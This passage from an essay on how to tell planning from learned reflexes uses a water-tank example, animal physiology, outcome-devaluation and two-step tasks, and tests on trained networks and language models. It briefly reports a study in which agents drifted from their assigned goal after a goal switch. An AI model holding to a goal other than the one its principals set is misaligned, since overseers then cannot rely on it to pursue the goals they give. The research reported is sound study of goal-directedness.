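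Mice drink more shortly before they sleep, although they are not short of water. Gizowski, Zaelzer and Bourque (2016), in *Clock-driven vasopressin neurotransmission mediates anticipatory thirst prior to sleep*, compared how much mice drank in two consecutive two-hour periods, the second ending half an hour before their usual sleeping time. The mice drank significantly more in the second period. Their blood was no more concentrated, its volume had not dropped and their body temperature had not risen, so none of the usual triggers of thirst explained the increase.

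When researchers withheld the extra water, the mice were dehydrated near the end of the sleep period. So an observer who saw only the drinking and its benefit might well say that the mouse drinks because it foresees going without water while it sleeps.

The surge in drinking before sleep has a simpler mechanism. Certain neurons in the brain's central clock become active before sleep and release the hormone vasopressin onto neurons that drive thirst. Gizowski and colleagues used mice whose vasopressin neurons they could switch on or off with coloured light. Switching on the release about an hour before the usual surge made the mice drink about 0.50 millilitres an hour, close to the 0.43 that untreated mice of the same strain drank during the natural surge. Blocking the release at the usual time abolished the surge, and mice without the receptor for this vasopressin signal had no surge.

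The system predicts a long period with little drinking, and a clock and some inherited wiring store that prediction. If a mouse's day suddenly moved by six hours, the prediction would be wrong, and the mouse would keep drinking at the old time until its clock adjusted. The researchers could also produce anticipatory thirst with a lamp, without changing anything about the night ahead.

### Responses to food and water before the body absorbs them

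A clock can't predict meals that come at irregular times, but an animal can see, smell and taste food long before the food changes its blood. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded two kinds of neuron in awake mice. AgRP neurons promote eating and are active in a hungry animal, while POMC neurons restrain eating. When a hungry mouse detected food, the AgRP neurons became less active and the POMC neurons became active within seconds, before the mouse had eaten anything. Physiologists had previously thought that both kinds slowly tracked the body's energy reserves. Signals the mouse had learned to associate with food can have the same effect. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes a pathway by which the smell of food alone can contribute to feeling full.

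Thirst works similarly. Water takes minutes to reach the blood, so an animal that drank until its blood was back to normal would drink too much. Zimmerman and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded thirst-promoting neurons in mice and found that they respond during drinking. According to the review *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, such neurons combine signals from the mouth with information about the composition of the blood. They also respond to eating, which will soon make the blood more concentrated, and this helps explain why animals drink with meals.

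The same forecast also affects the kidneys through vasopressin, which makes them retain water in addition to its role in the clock circuit. *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality* (Kim, Madara and colleagues, 2021) reports that drinking rapidly suppresses the neurons that release vasopressin and eating rapidly stimulates them. These neurons also respond to actual changes in the blood, so a single cell type receives both feedforward and feedback signals. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) points out that two separate circuits carry the anticipatory signals.

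These neurons come closer to planning than the bacteria or the clock do, because they partly predict the result of something the animal is doing. The thirst neurons quieten before drinking dilutes the blood, and by roughly the right amount. But a planner also predicts the results of actions it has not taken, and compares them to choose what to do. The thirst neurons would need only a fixed conversion from sensations in the mouth to expected water. Such a conversion can go wrong fairly easily. Cooling the mouth relieves thirst although it adds no water to the blood, and the smell of a meal that never arrives could quieten hunger neurons in the same way.

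### Drug tolerance and familiar surroundings

The clearest case of a learned cue comes from drug users. Heroin slows breathing, and the body counteracts this. Siegel (2016), in *The Heroin Overdose Mystery*, explains that when somebody repeatedly takes the drug in the same place, the place begins to trigger the counteracting response. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral signal comes to trigger a response because something important has regularly followed it. The response starts before the drug takes effect and accounts for part of the user's tolerance. In an unfamiliar place the response may not start, so a dose the user normally survives can be fatal.

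Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982) tested the idea on rats in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*. According to the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, the rats received daily injections for 30 days, with heroin in one setting and a harmless sugar solution in another. They then received a larger dose than they were used to. Florida Tech's *Classically Conditioned Drug Tolerance* reports that 32% of the rats died when they got the large dose in the heroin setting, and 64% when they got it in the sugar setting. Both groups had the same history with the drug, so the difference came from the surroundings. Siegel reports that experiments with alcohol and the sedative pentobarbital also found higher mortality in the unfamiliar setting.

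Nobody can run this experiment on people, and the human evidence is weaker because it relies on what survivors and witnesses remember. Gerevich, Bácskai and colleagues (2005), in *Pavlovian conditioning as a risk factor of heroin 'overdose' death*, mention Siegel's interviews with ten heroin overdose survivors, seven of whom had taken the drug in unusual circumstances. They also describe the death of K.J., a man in Budapest who had used heroin for about four years, normally at home with his wife. One day he injected alone in a public toilet, where he had never injected before, and died. The dose was about the same as the day before, others who had bought from the same dealer were unharmed, and the morphine in his blood was far below the level expected to kill an experienced user.

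Conditioning explains only part of tolerance. Researchers have proposed many other explanations, as the title of *Narrative review of the scientific and methodological explanations for 101 mechanisms* suggests, and about a third of the rats died even in the familiar setting. But if Siegel has explained K.J.'s case correctly, it provides evidence that the rats cannot, because K.J. knew he was about to inject heroin. A planner with that knowledge would have prepared in any room, but his body's preparation depended on the usual place and company, regardless of what he knew.

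Taking the drug in the public toilet was like a draw from the tank without the cue light, because the body did not counteract the effect in advance. In a familiar room with no drug, the body may make the opposite mistake and counteract an effect that never comes. An association in the nervous system stores the prediction, and it need not contain any information about what the response achieves.

### Three generative models

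Theorists have tried to say exactly what separates these cases from planning. Several work within active inference, the theory that Sacco linked to allostasis, and describe each kind of regulator by its generative model. A generative model describes, in probabilities, how hidden causes produce what a system senses. For the tank, it could give the probability of each sensor reading at each true water level. The system can use the model to predict readings or to infer the water level from a reading.

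Tschantz, Barca and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using active inference*, gave simulated agents three generative models for regulating the body. All the agents aimed to reduce the gap between the bodily sensations they expected and those they received. The homeostatic agent modelled only the body's present state and corrected deviations after sensing them. The allostatic agent also modelled how the body's state would change after a signal, and began to compensate before the deviation appeared. The goal-directed agent modelled the effects of different courses of action and picked the one it predicted would bring its sensations closest to those it expected.

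Translated to the tank, a homeostatic model needs little more than the sensor and an expected level of 20. An allostatic model adds the chance of a draw given the light:

P(draw at step t + 3 | light at step t)

The valve does not appear in this expression. It appears in what a goal-directed model adds:

P(level at step t + 1 | level at step t, valve setting, draw)

A system can use the last expression to predict what the level would be if it opened the valve now and what it would be if it did not. The allostatic model cannot make these predictions, however accurately it forecasts the draw. It can only pass the forecast to a mechanism that already produces a suitable response, for instance by raising the set-point of a feedback loop.

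The simulations show that one theory can express all three forms of control, and that agents behave differently depending on which model their designers gave them. The simulations are less useful to a tester, who has to infer the model from the behaviour, because an agent that acts before a deviation could have either of the last two models.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) make the same boundary a condition for cognition in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*. They object to definitions that count any organism that adjusts to its surroundings as cognitive, including bacteria. They propose that a cognitive system must be able to detach from the present and model counterfactual possibilities, meaning situations that would come about if it acted in a certain way. By this criterion, the bacterium that turns on its maltose genes early is adaptive but not cognitive. The same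 is true of the clock that makes a mouse thirsty, although the mouse may have other abilities that meet the criterion.

Many biologists use the word "cognition" more broadly than Corcoran and colleagues do. A test for goal pursuit can still use their idea that whether a system's predictions vary with the action matters more than how many things it predicts or how far ahead.

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) argue in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* that Pavlovian responses, habits and goal-directed actions, which psychologists usually treat as separate processes, all use the same kind of inference. They arrange these processes in a hierarchy, where each higher level supplies context for the ones below. A reflex that protects body temperature sits near the bottom. A higher level may adjust it when a signal of cold appears, and a still higher level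 may decide whether to go out into the cold at all. If they are right, there is no sharp line between these mechanisms, and asking whether an animal "is" a planner may be a poor question.

The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, and Pezzulo is an author of both papers and of the simulations. Levels can use the same method of inference to infer different things. At some level the predictions begin to depend on the action, which is a difference in kind, but how much that level controls behaviour is a matter of degree. A well-practised driver can predict what would happen on another route and still take the usual turning out of habit. Psychologists measure this control in rats by making a food unattractive and seeing how much less the rats work for it. For a trained network too, the sensible result may be the proportion of its early action that comes from prediction rather than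 from a learned response.

### The cue rule in the tank

A network can prepare for the draw without containing anything like the last expression. Suppose training has produced this rule: if the light came on at step 1, open the valve fully at steps 3 and 4; at all other steps, add or drain enough to bring the reading back to 20, up to the limit of 2 units.

In an ordinary run, this rule sets the valve just as the best policy does, so its cost is also 8. To follow the rule, the network has to remember for a few steps that the light came on and respond in a fixed way. It doesn't need to know the size of the draw, or even that opening the valve raises the water level. If someone secretly reversed the valve so that "open" drained the tank, the rule would still open it at steps 3 and 4.

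The rule can also hedge, as the bacteria do. Suppose a draw follows the light only half the time. Always preparing in full then costs 16 on average, and never preparing costs 28. Opening the valve by two-thirds of a unit at step 3 and fully at step 4, with feedback afterwards, brings the average down to about 10.7. To find the best opening a at step 3 when the draw comes with probability p, one minimises the expected cost

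a² + p[(a − 4)² + (a − 2)²] + (1 − p)[(a + 2)² + a²]

The first term is the early deviation, and the brackets hold the later deviations with and without a draw. For p of at least one quarter, the minimum is at a = (8p − 2)/3, which is 2 when the light is always right and two-thirds when it is right half the time. A person has to do some algebra to find this minimum, but training can reach it just by adjusting one number up or down according to the score. The finished network can then apply the result without repeating any of the reasoning.

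Having more than one kind of draw changes little. If a green light signaled a draw of 4 units, the best response would be to add 1 unit at step 3, 2 at step 4 and 1 at step 5, for a cost of 2. A network could store that response as a second entry. From outside, the network would look as though it had worked out how much water each draw required.

A planner produces the same behaviour by comparing sequences of valve settings. If the valve moves in whole units, it has five settings at each of seven steps, which gives 78,125 possible sequences. Only one has a cost of 8, and the cue rule produces it too. The planner and the rule therefore match at every step of an ordinary run, so repeating the run would not tell them apart.

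## Changing the task to tell a planner from a learned reflex

A planner and the cue rule set the tank's valve identically in ordinary runs, but differently when the task changes. If an experimenter tells the network that the next draw will be small, a planner works out new valve settings, while the cue rule fills the tank as usual. In a change test, the experimenter changes one fact of the task, tells the system, and checks whether it adjusts its action accordingly. Without the announcement, the test would show little, because anything that learns can eventually adapt by trial and error. For the same reason, the experimenter should look at how the system acts before it has experienced the results of acting on the new information.

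Psychologists developed tests of this kind for rats, which raise the same problem as the network. An observer sees the animal do something useful and wants to know whether it acts in order to get that result.

### Spoiling the reward

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing after food has so often followed. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished these explanations using outcome devaluation, which lowers the food's value to the rat while the rat is away from the lever. Their rats earned one food by pressing and received another for free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation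 on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets and the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Back at the lever, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

The lever delivered no pellets during this final test. If it had, a rat could have stopped pressing because each press now brought something unpleasant, which takes no foresight. Instead, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Sickness in general can't explain the difference, since the control group had an equally strong aversion to the other food. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that earn different flavours, only one of which the experimenter spoils. A rat that has merely lost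 its appetite presses both levers less, not just the one that earns the spoiled flavour.

After long training, rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want, and psychologists call this a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats pressed less for unwanted food after 16 training sessions but not after 31, as expected. However, they also failed to adjust after only two or eight sessions. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recount in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in people through very long training and failed each time. A tester therefore can't infer from the amount of training whether a network has a habit, and has to test the finished network.

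A rat may also keep pressing because it doesn't yet know that the food is bad. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson found that thirsty rats that fell ill once after drinking sugar water kept pressing for it until they had tasted it again. The psychologist Robert Rescorla saw pressing drop without the second taste. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in a row for the sugar water, and their results suggest why the findings differ. After the illness, the rats immediately cut back on the action just before the reward, but they cut back on the earlier action only if they had tasted the sugar water again. A rat or network that plans but hasn't learned that the reward has changed looks just like one acting from habit.

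### Breaking the link between action and result

Devaluation changes what a result is worth. Contingency degradation changes whether the action produces it. Psychologists measure the link as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

An experimenter can reduce ΔP to zero by giving rewards just as often when the subject does nothing. The action is still followed by a reward as often as before, so a habit sustained by this pairing should persist, while a subject that acts to get the reward no longer has a reason to act.

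*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) reports this test on 27 patients and 27 healthy volunteers. Participants could press a space bar once a second to win 25 pence. When a press paid with probability 0.6 and waiting paid nothing, the volunteers pressed in 62% of the seconds. When waiting also paid with probability 0.6, they pressed in 29%. When pressing raised the probability of winning by only 0.3, the patients pressed more than the volunteers, yet they judged the effect of pressing about as accurately. A network could also know what the valve does but make less use of that knowledge when it acts, so the test has to measure both.

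Most animal versions of this test have a drawback as models for testing networks, which is that the behavior changes slowly. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, mice pressed a lever less after food began to arrive at random. They checked the food tray as often as before, so they had not lost interest in food. But the decline took eight days of training, so it could have come from relearning. Announcing the change avoids this ambiguity.

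### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment provides one informative moment per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) adapts the idea into a game that provides hundreds per player. A player picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the odds are reversed for B. The player then picks an option on that screen, and each option pays money with a probability that drifts slowly during the game.

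The telling rounds are those in which a rare transition ends in a win. Suppose a player picks A, lands on blue by chance and wins. Model-free reinforcement learning, which raises the value of whatever action came before a reward, makes A more attractive. A model-based player uses the transition probabilities to work out each symbol's value:

Q(A) = P(pink | A) × V(pink) + P(blue | A) × V(blue)

If both screens were worth 0.5 before the win and the win raises blue's value to 0.75, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575. B, which usually leads to blue, is worth 0.675, so the model-based player switches to B after winning with A.

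Seventeen people played 201 rounds each, and as a group they showed both tendencies. A win made players more likely to repeat their first choice, but after a rare transition this effect was weaker than the simple reward rule predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each player, the median weight was 39% for the model-based method and 61% for the model-free one. The game can therefore measure how much a player relies on each method, which makes it suitable for testing systems that combine planning with habit.

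### Habits that pass for planning

One weakness of the popular two-step task is that planning barely improves a player's results. Akam and colleagues simulated optimised players on the original version and found that the model-based player won 55.7% of rounds, the model-free player 55.8% and a random player 50%. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no gain from planning. Players that can plan may therefore not do so. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of model-based play in the two-step task even among healthy volunteers. Poor results on this task are therefore weak evidence that a system can't plan.

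Making the game more predictable gives planning an advantage but can make the standard analysis misleading. In Akam and colleagues' simplified version, common transitions happened 80% of the time, and one screen gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, swapping every 50 rounds. The model-based player now won 64.9% of rounds, against 59.4% for the model-free one. But the standard analysis made the model-free player look model-based too. When that player picks the better symbol, it tends to favor that symbol already, and the better symbol also leads to more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. The player therefore repeats its choice after the same events that should make a planner repeat it. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices corrects this error.

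No such correction removes the more serious confound, a reflex that uses the last reward as a cue. It needs four entries: after a win on pink, pick A; after a win on blue, pick B; after a loss on pink, pick B; after a loss on blue, pick A. A player with this rule switches to B after a rare win on blue, just as a planner does, but without predicting where B leads. The rule is detectable because only the last round affects the player's choice. In a more refined version, which Akam and colleagues call the latent-state strategy, the player uses many rounds to judge which screen currently offers the better chance of a win, then picks the symbol stored for that screen. This strategy won about as often as the planner, and the two looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could separate them by comparing how well each strategy fitted the choices, but they had simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds, and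 people usually play about 200.

The successor representation lies between habit and planning. It stores how often each later state has followed a given state or action, and multiplies those frequencies by what the later states are worth now. For symbol A it would store 0.7 for pink and 0.3 for blue. With the values above, it computes 0.575 for A and 0.675 for B, the same values a planner would, so the two-step task can't distinguish them. It can also pass a devaluation test, because it uses the devalued outcome's new value in the sum. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* models the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, as such a learner and simulates it on the two-step task.

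To counter all of these, Akam and colleagues suggest also reversing the transitions, so that A now usually leads to blue. This breaks the fixed link between where a win occurred and which symbol to pick next. The frequencies in a successor representation also go out of date until new experience corrects them. A planner that learns of the reversal changes one fact in its model and recalculates.

### Four altered tanks

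The tank allows the same kinds of change. Lowering the set-point changes the value of a result, as devaluation does, and reversing the valve changes the effect of the action. An experimenter can also change the size of the draw or the signal that precedes it. The table gives the cost of each run for the reactive controller, the cue rule and a planner that has correctly interpreted the announcement.

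| Announced change | Planner | Cue rule | Reactive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary run) | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| Draw cut from 6 units to 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Valve reversed | 8 | 700 | 344 |
| Light replaced by a new signal with the same meaning | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Set-point lowered to 14 from step 5 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

When the draw is only 2 units, the planner opens the valve fully at step 4 and cancels the draw as it happens. The cue rule still fills the tank to 22 beforehand. Its cost is 8, the same as in an ordinary run, but the reactive controller now does better because it doesn't prepare at all.

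Reversing the valve does the most damage. A command of +2 now drains 2 units, and the cue rule and the reactive controller keep sending the commands that used to work:

| Step | Cue rule: command | Cue rule: level | Cue rule: cost | Reactive: command | Reactive: level | Reactive: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
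| 4 (draw of 6) | +2 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 14 | 36 |
| 5 | +2 | 8 | 144 | +2 | 12 | 64 |
| 6 | +2 | 6 | 196 | +2 | 10 | 100 |
| 7 | +2 | 4 | 256 | +2 | 8 | 144 |
| Total | | | 700 | | | 344 |

The planner sends −2 at steps 3, 4 and 5, which fills the tank as before, for a cost of 8. The other two enlarge the error each time they try to correct it. Most of the cue rule's 700 comes from this runaway feedback after the draw, so its commands at steps 3 and 4 are better evidence about its preparation than the total is. If its feedback adapted to the reversed valve but its prepared response did not, the levels from step 3 would be 18, 10, 12, 14 and 16, for a cost of 220.

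Replacing the light removes the cue rule's trigger, so the rule falls back on feedback, like the reactive controller. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a parallel in rats, whose habitual pressing depended on the signal present in training. But a scheduled anticipator that counts steps would still score 8 because it never used the light, so the runs without a cue are still needed to detect counting.

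When the set-point falls to 14, the first level scored against it is the one the network reads at the start of step 5, just after the draw. The draw takes the tank from 20 to 14, so the best policy is to do nothing. The planner does nothing because it predicts this drop, and the reactive controller does nothing because it never detects an error. Both have a penalty of zero, while the cue rule fills the tank and then has to drain it. These figures assume that the feedback in all three follows the new set-point. A reactive controller with a built-in set-point of 20 would refill the tank after the draw and incur a penalty of 56.

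No single change is enough to tell a planner from every reflex. The new signal leaves the cue rule and the reactive controller tied, and the lower set-point leaves the planner and the reactive controller tied. The smaller draw and the reversed valve give all three different scores, but a slightly more complex reflex could pass either test. For example, a network might flip the sign of every command when told that the valve is reversed, and it would then score 8, the same as the planner. If the draw also shrinks to 2 units, that network still scores 8, while a planner brings its score down to 0 by sending a single −2 at step 4. Experimenters should therefore combine changes, using combinations that the network didn't meet in training. A network with a successor representation might cope with a lower set-point, but if the valve were also reversed, its stored record would still link opening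 the valve to a rising level.

### Getting the news to a network with frozen weights

With training switched off during the test, the network's weights stay frozen, and news of a change has to arrive through its inputs.

The simplest way to change the task for a language model is to edit its prompt, and experiments on people offer examples of how to describe the change. In a task described in *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa*, experimenters show participants pictures of the possible outcomes and cross out those that now lose points. Participants in *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* read that some vending machines were malfunctioning and sometimes released a snack at random. A model that runs the tank could read in its prompt that the valve now works backwards.

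Because a small network can't read, the experimenter can supply the size of the draw, the direction of the valve and the set-point as extra inputs. These inputs must vary during training, or the network won't learn what they mean. If training covers every combination, though, the network can store an answer for each, so the experimenter should hold some combinations back for the test.

A network that carries information from one step to the next can also learn about the change from experience within an episode. Before the test, it might open the valve by 1 unit and observe that the level falls by 1. Networks can learn a lot this way. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) cites work by Laskin and colleagues in which a model with fixed weights improved on choice problems whose best options were the opposite of those in its training. But the practice runs shouldn't include the draw, because a network that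 has already had a bad result from its old response may drop that response without forecasting anything.

The experimenter must then check that the network has registered the reversal. With a language model, the experimenter can ask a separate copy what the level will be if it opens the valve by 2, so that the question doesn't cue the copy under test. To check without language, the experimenter can start the reversed tank at 23 units with no draw coming. A network that has registered the reversal will send +2 and then +1 to bring the level back to 20. If it can do that but still sends +2 before a draw, it has registered the reversal but doesn't use it to prepare, much like the patients at the space bar. If it also fails the simple correction, the experimenter can't conclude anything about planning.

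A model may also respond to the form of a description instead of its meaning. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model fine-tuned to choose among tools from written task descriptions. The model coped with paraphrases it had never seen, and a control with shuffled descriptions indicated that it was using the descriptions' meaning. Copies rewarded for the final outcome made choices close to those calculated over all the remaining steps, while copies rewarded one step at a time made choices like those calculated only one step ahead. The training reward can therefore affect how many future steps a model's choices reflect, even when every copy reads the same facts.

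A tester who changes an agent's goal also needs to check that the agent has adopted the new one. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents manage simulated investments, switched their goal between profit and low emissions, and asked them at the end what they were aiming for. Agents that had drifted from their assigned goal after a switch nearly always described a mixture of the two. An agent told to hold the tank at 14 might likewise aim for something between 14 and 20, and a tester who assumed it had adopted 14 would mistake its valve settings for bad planning.

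### The two-step task in trained networks

In the best-known result of this kind, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind (2018, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*) trained recurrent networks, whose activity at one step feeds into the next, on a long series of related tasks. At each step, a network received its current observation, last action and last reward. The researchers adjusted the weights by model-free reinforcement learning, then froze them. In the two-step task, all eight trained networks tended to repeat a choice that was rewarded after a common transition and abandon one that was rewarded after a rare transition. They behaved as if they were model-based, although their training used no model of the task.

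The weights were fixed, so the adjustment from round to round had to come from the network's activity. Wang and colleagues concluded that one learning method had produced another, and proposed that dopamine might train the brain's prefrontal cortex in the same way. An earlier report on this line of work, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), found the same pattern and noted that performance fell to chance when the network did not receive its rewards as input. Citing Akam and colleagues, it also warned that the pattern could be interpreted in other ways.

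The warning was justified. *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Li and Mattar, 2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and compared their choices with several candidate strategies. Planning and the latent-state strategy fitted best overall, but only the latent-state strategy matched the networks' probabilities of choosing each action from round to round. Further training brought the networks closer to it. The apparent planning was therefore probably a sophisticated habit in which the networks inferred which screen was giving rewards and chose the action associated with it. Wang and colleagues had checked that choices depended on several past rounds, which rules out a reflex tied to the last reward but not the latent-state strategy.

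Later work added the reversals that Akam and colleagues had recommended. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* trained a system of networks on a version of the game in which a signal announces when the transitions have switched. Its preprint, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), reports that disabling one of the networks moved the choices away from the model-based pattern. This is better evidence of planning than the original game provides, but a lookup table could still produce the same choices. There are two arrangements of the transitions, and either of two screens can be the better one, so four stored answers would cover every case. Using a transition probability that was absent from training would be a harder test.

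### Change tests on language models

Schulz and Scheuber point to an early result in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed signs of planning with a model of its actions in a text-based choice task. More recent studies examine Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that any agent performing the two-step task needs a mechanism that uses the transition structure to evaluate its choices, in addition to learning from feedback and memory. That overstates what the task requires, because the latent-state strategy wins as often as planning does, even though it doesn't predict where a choice leads.

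Centaur also had trouble with a much simpler change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gave it a choice between two options and switched which one was rewarded partway through. Across 32 simulated runs, Centaur's preference for the option that was no longer rewarded fell only weakly on average, and in some runs it did not fall at all. Centaur had been trained on a similar task with several reversals, so the format was familiar. It can predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones, but it adapts poorly when it has to rely on its own earlier choices.

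Other language models do better. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), people and models learned whether to answer left or right to four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq". Occasionally, without notice, the correct answers to all four words flipped. A learner that has grasped this structure can change all its answers after unexpected feedback on one word, while one that treats the words separately has to discover each flip individually. The people and several open-weight models changed their answers in step with the flips. This is good evidence that the models infer hidden facts from feedback, but a model could do this with two stored sets of answers and a way of telling which applies. The latent-state strategy in the two-step task works the same way.

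The closest thing to a devaluation test on current language models varies the value of success. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, pairs of identical writing and translation tasks that differed only in what would follow from success, such as how many lives it would save in a particular country. Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared the results. The models did not reliably do better work for the outcomes they preferred. A planner that cared about the outcome and could work harder should do so for a better one. But a model may already be writing as well as it can in both cases, or it may not believe that either outcome will follow. Asking it to choose between two actions, one of which has just lost its value, would avoid the first problem.

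Holding on to a goal is harder to interpret. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured how much better an alternative had to be before a model gave up its current goal. Most models differed from people. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to human behaviour, though it may have seen the published human data in training. A model can also persist because it is stuck repeating itself. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its persistence measure cannot distinguish habit from deliberation.

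*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found both planning and a learned association in the same agent. In a grid where the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. In other grids the key was useless, yet its presence still influenced the agent's route. The study conjectures that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. Testing only the locked grid would not have shown whether the agent fetched the key to open the door or because of this association.

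Schulz and Scheuber concentrate on a further difficulty, which arises when models learn from text. A language model has read many descriptions of how sensible people respond when circumstances change, so it may reproduce the response without the process that produces it in people. They recommend showing the test to models from other developers and asking them to predict the result. If the prediction is right, we can't tell from the result whether the tested model has that process or is continuing familiar text. This problem is serious for questionnaires about feelings. It is smaller for a tank with unusual numbers, because text about sensible people doesn't contain the right valve settings, so a model that finds them must have worked them out somehow.

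Schulz and Scheuber also describe how to run a full devaluation test on an AI agent. Two identical copies of the agent learn which response to each cue brings a reward, one with brief training and the other with much longer training. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by announcing the change or by cutting that outcome's reward to zero without notice in a separate phase. Each copy chooses again without feedback, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did, and a separate test checks whether it knows which response earns which outcome. Because several mechanisms could produce even a correct result, Schulz and Scheuber base their conclusions on interventions inside the network where its components can be told apart.

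An agent that has to keep 100 cans in a storeroom could take all four of the tank's tests by email. The street fair could shrink, or the warning could come from a new sender in an unfamiliar form. The owner could lower the target to 70 cans from the evening of the fair. The supplier could start selling boxes of ten instead of single cans, so an agent that needs 60 cans for the fair would have to order 6 boxes.

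## How much success it takes to show a world model

A sceptic can explain success on any change test by supposing that the network stored a larger table of responses. If a network succeeds with a reversed valve, it may have stored one set of responses for each direction. If it also succeeds with smaller draws, it may have stored one set for each combination of direction and size. Suppose the experimenter varies the size of the draw from 0 to 6 units, its timing from step 2 to step 7, the valve's direction, the valve's limit from 1 to 3 units, and the set-point from 10 to 30. That makes 7 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 21 = 5,292 tasks, and a network with a million weights has room to store seven valve settings for each.

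Several theorists have tried to prove that any system that succeeds enough must contain a model, whatever its mechanism. If they are right, even the table must contain the facts about the valve, and the remaining question is how much success is enough.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made the best-known attempt in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They divide a situation into a disturbance D, the regulator's response R, the state S of everything else, and an outcome Z that depends on R and S together. When a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, D includes the wind and the bird's angle, R happens in the hunter's brain, S covers the bird and the gun, and Z is a hit or a miss.

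Conant and Ashby also argue that correcting errors always leaves some variation, because there must be an error to respond to, while acting on the causes of errors can in principle be perfect.

They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is smaller when the outcomes are more alike. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so this regulator was not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator gives in a state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. The simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response for each state:

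R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system and conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must model its environment.

The proof is sound, but this is a very weak kind of model, because h can be any function. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) gives the example of a golf green that slopes so that every putt ends in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator there and a function of the hole's position, although it represents nothing about the hole. The cue rule for the tank gives one valve setting for each combination of step, light and reading, so it would count as a model too. Low entropy doesn't require good regulation either, since a tank that always stands at 5 units has an entropy of zero.

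*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the argument by requiring the regulator to store information before it is clear what information will be needed. Suppose a draw always follows a red light but follows an amber light only half the time, and the network must either prepare fully or not at all. Preparing is worthwhile if a draw follows more than a third of the time, so the network should prepare after both lights and doesn't need to store the colour. Now suppose a message at step 2 sometimes announces a fine of 120 for filling the tank needlessly. With a draw probability of p, preparing then costs 8p + 144(1 − p) on average and not preparing costs 56p, so the break-even point rises to p = 3/4. When the fine applies, the network should prepare only after red, so it has to store the colour. With enough different fines and rebates, any two probabilities call for different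 actions under some message, so the network has to store the probability itself.

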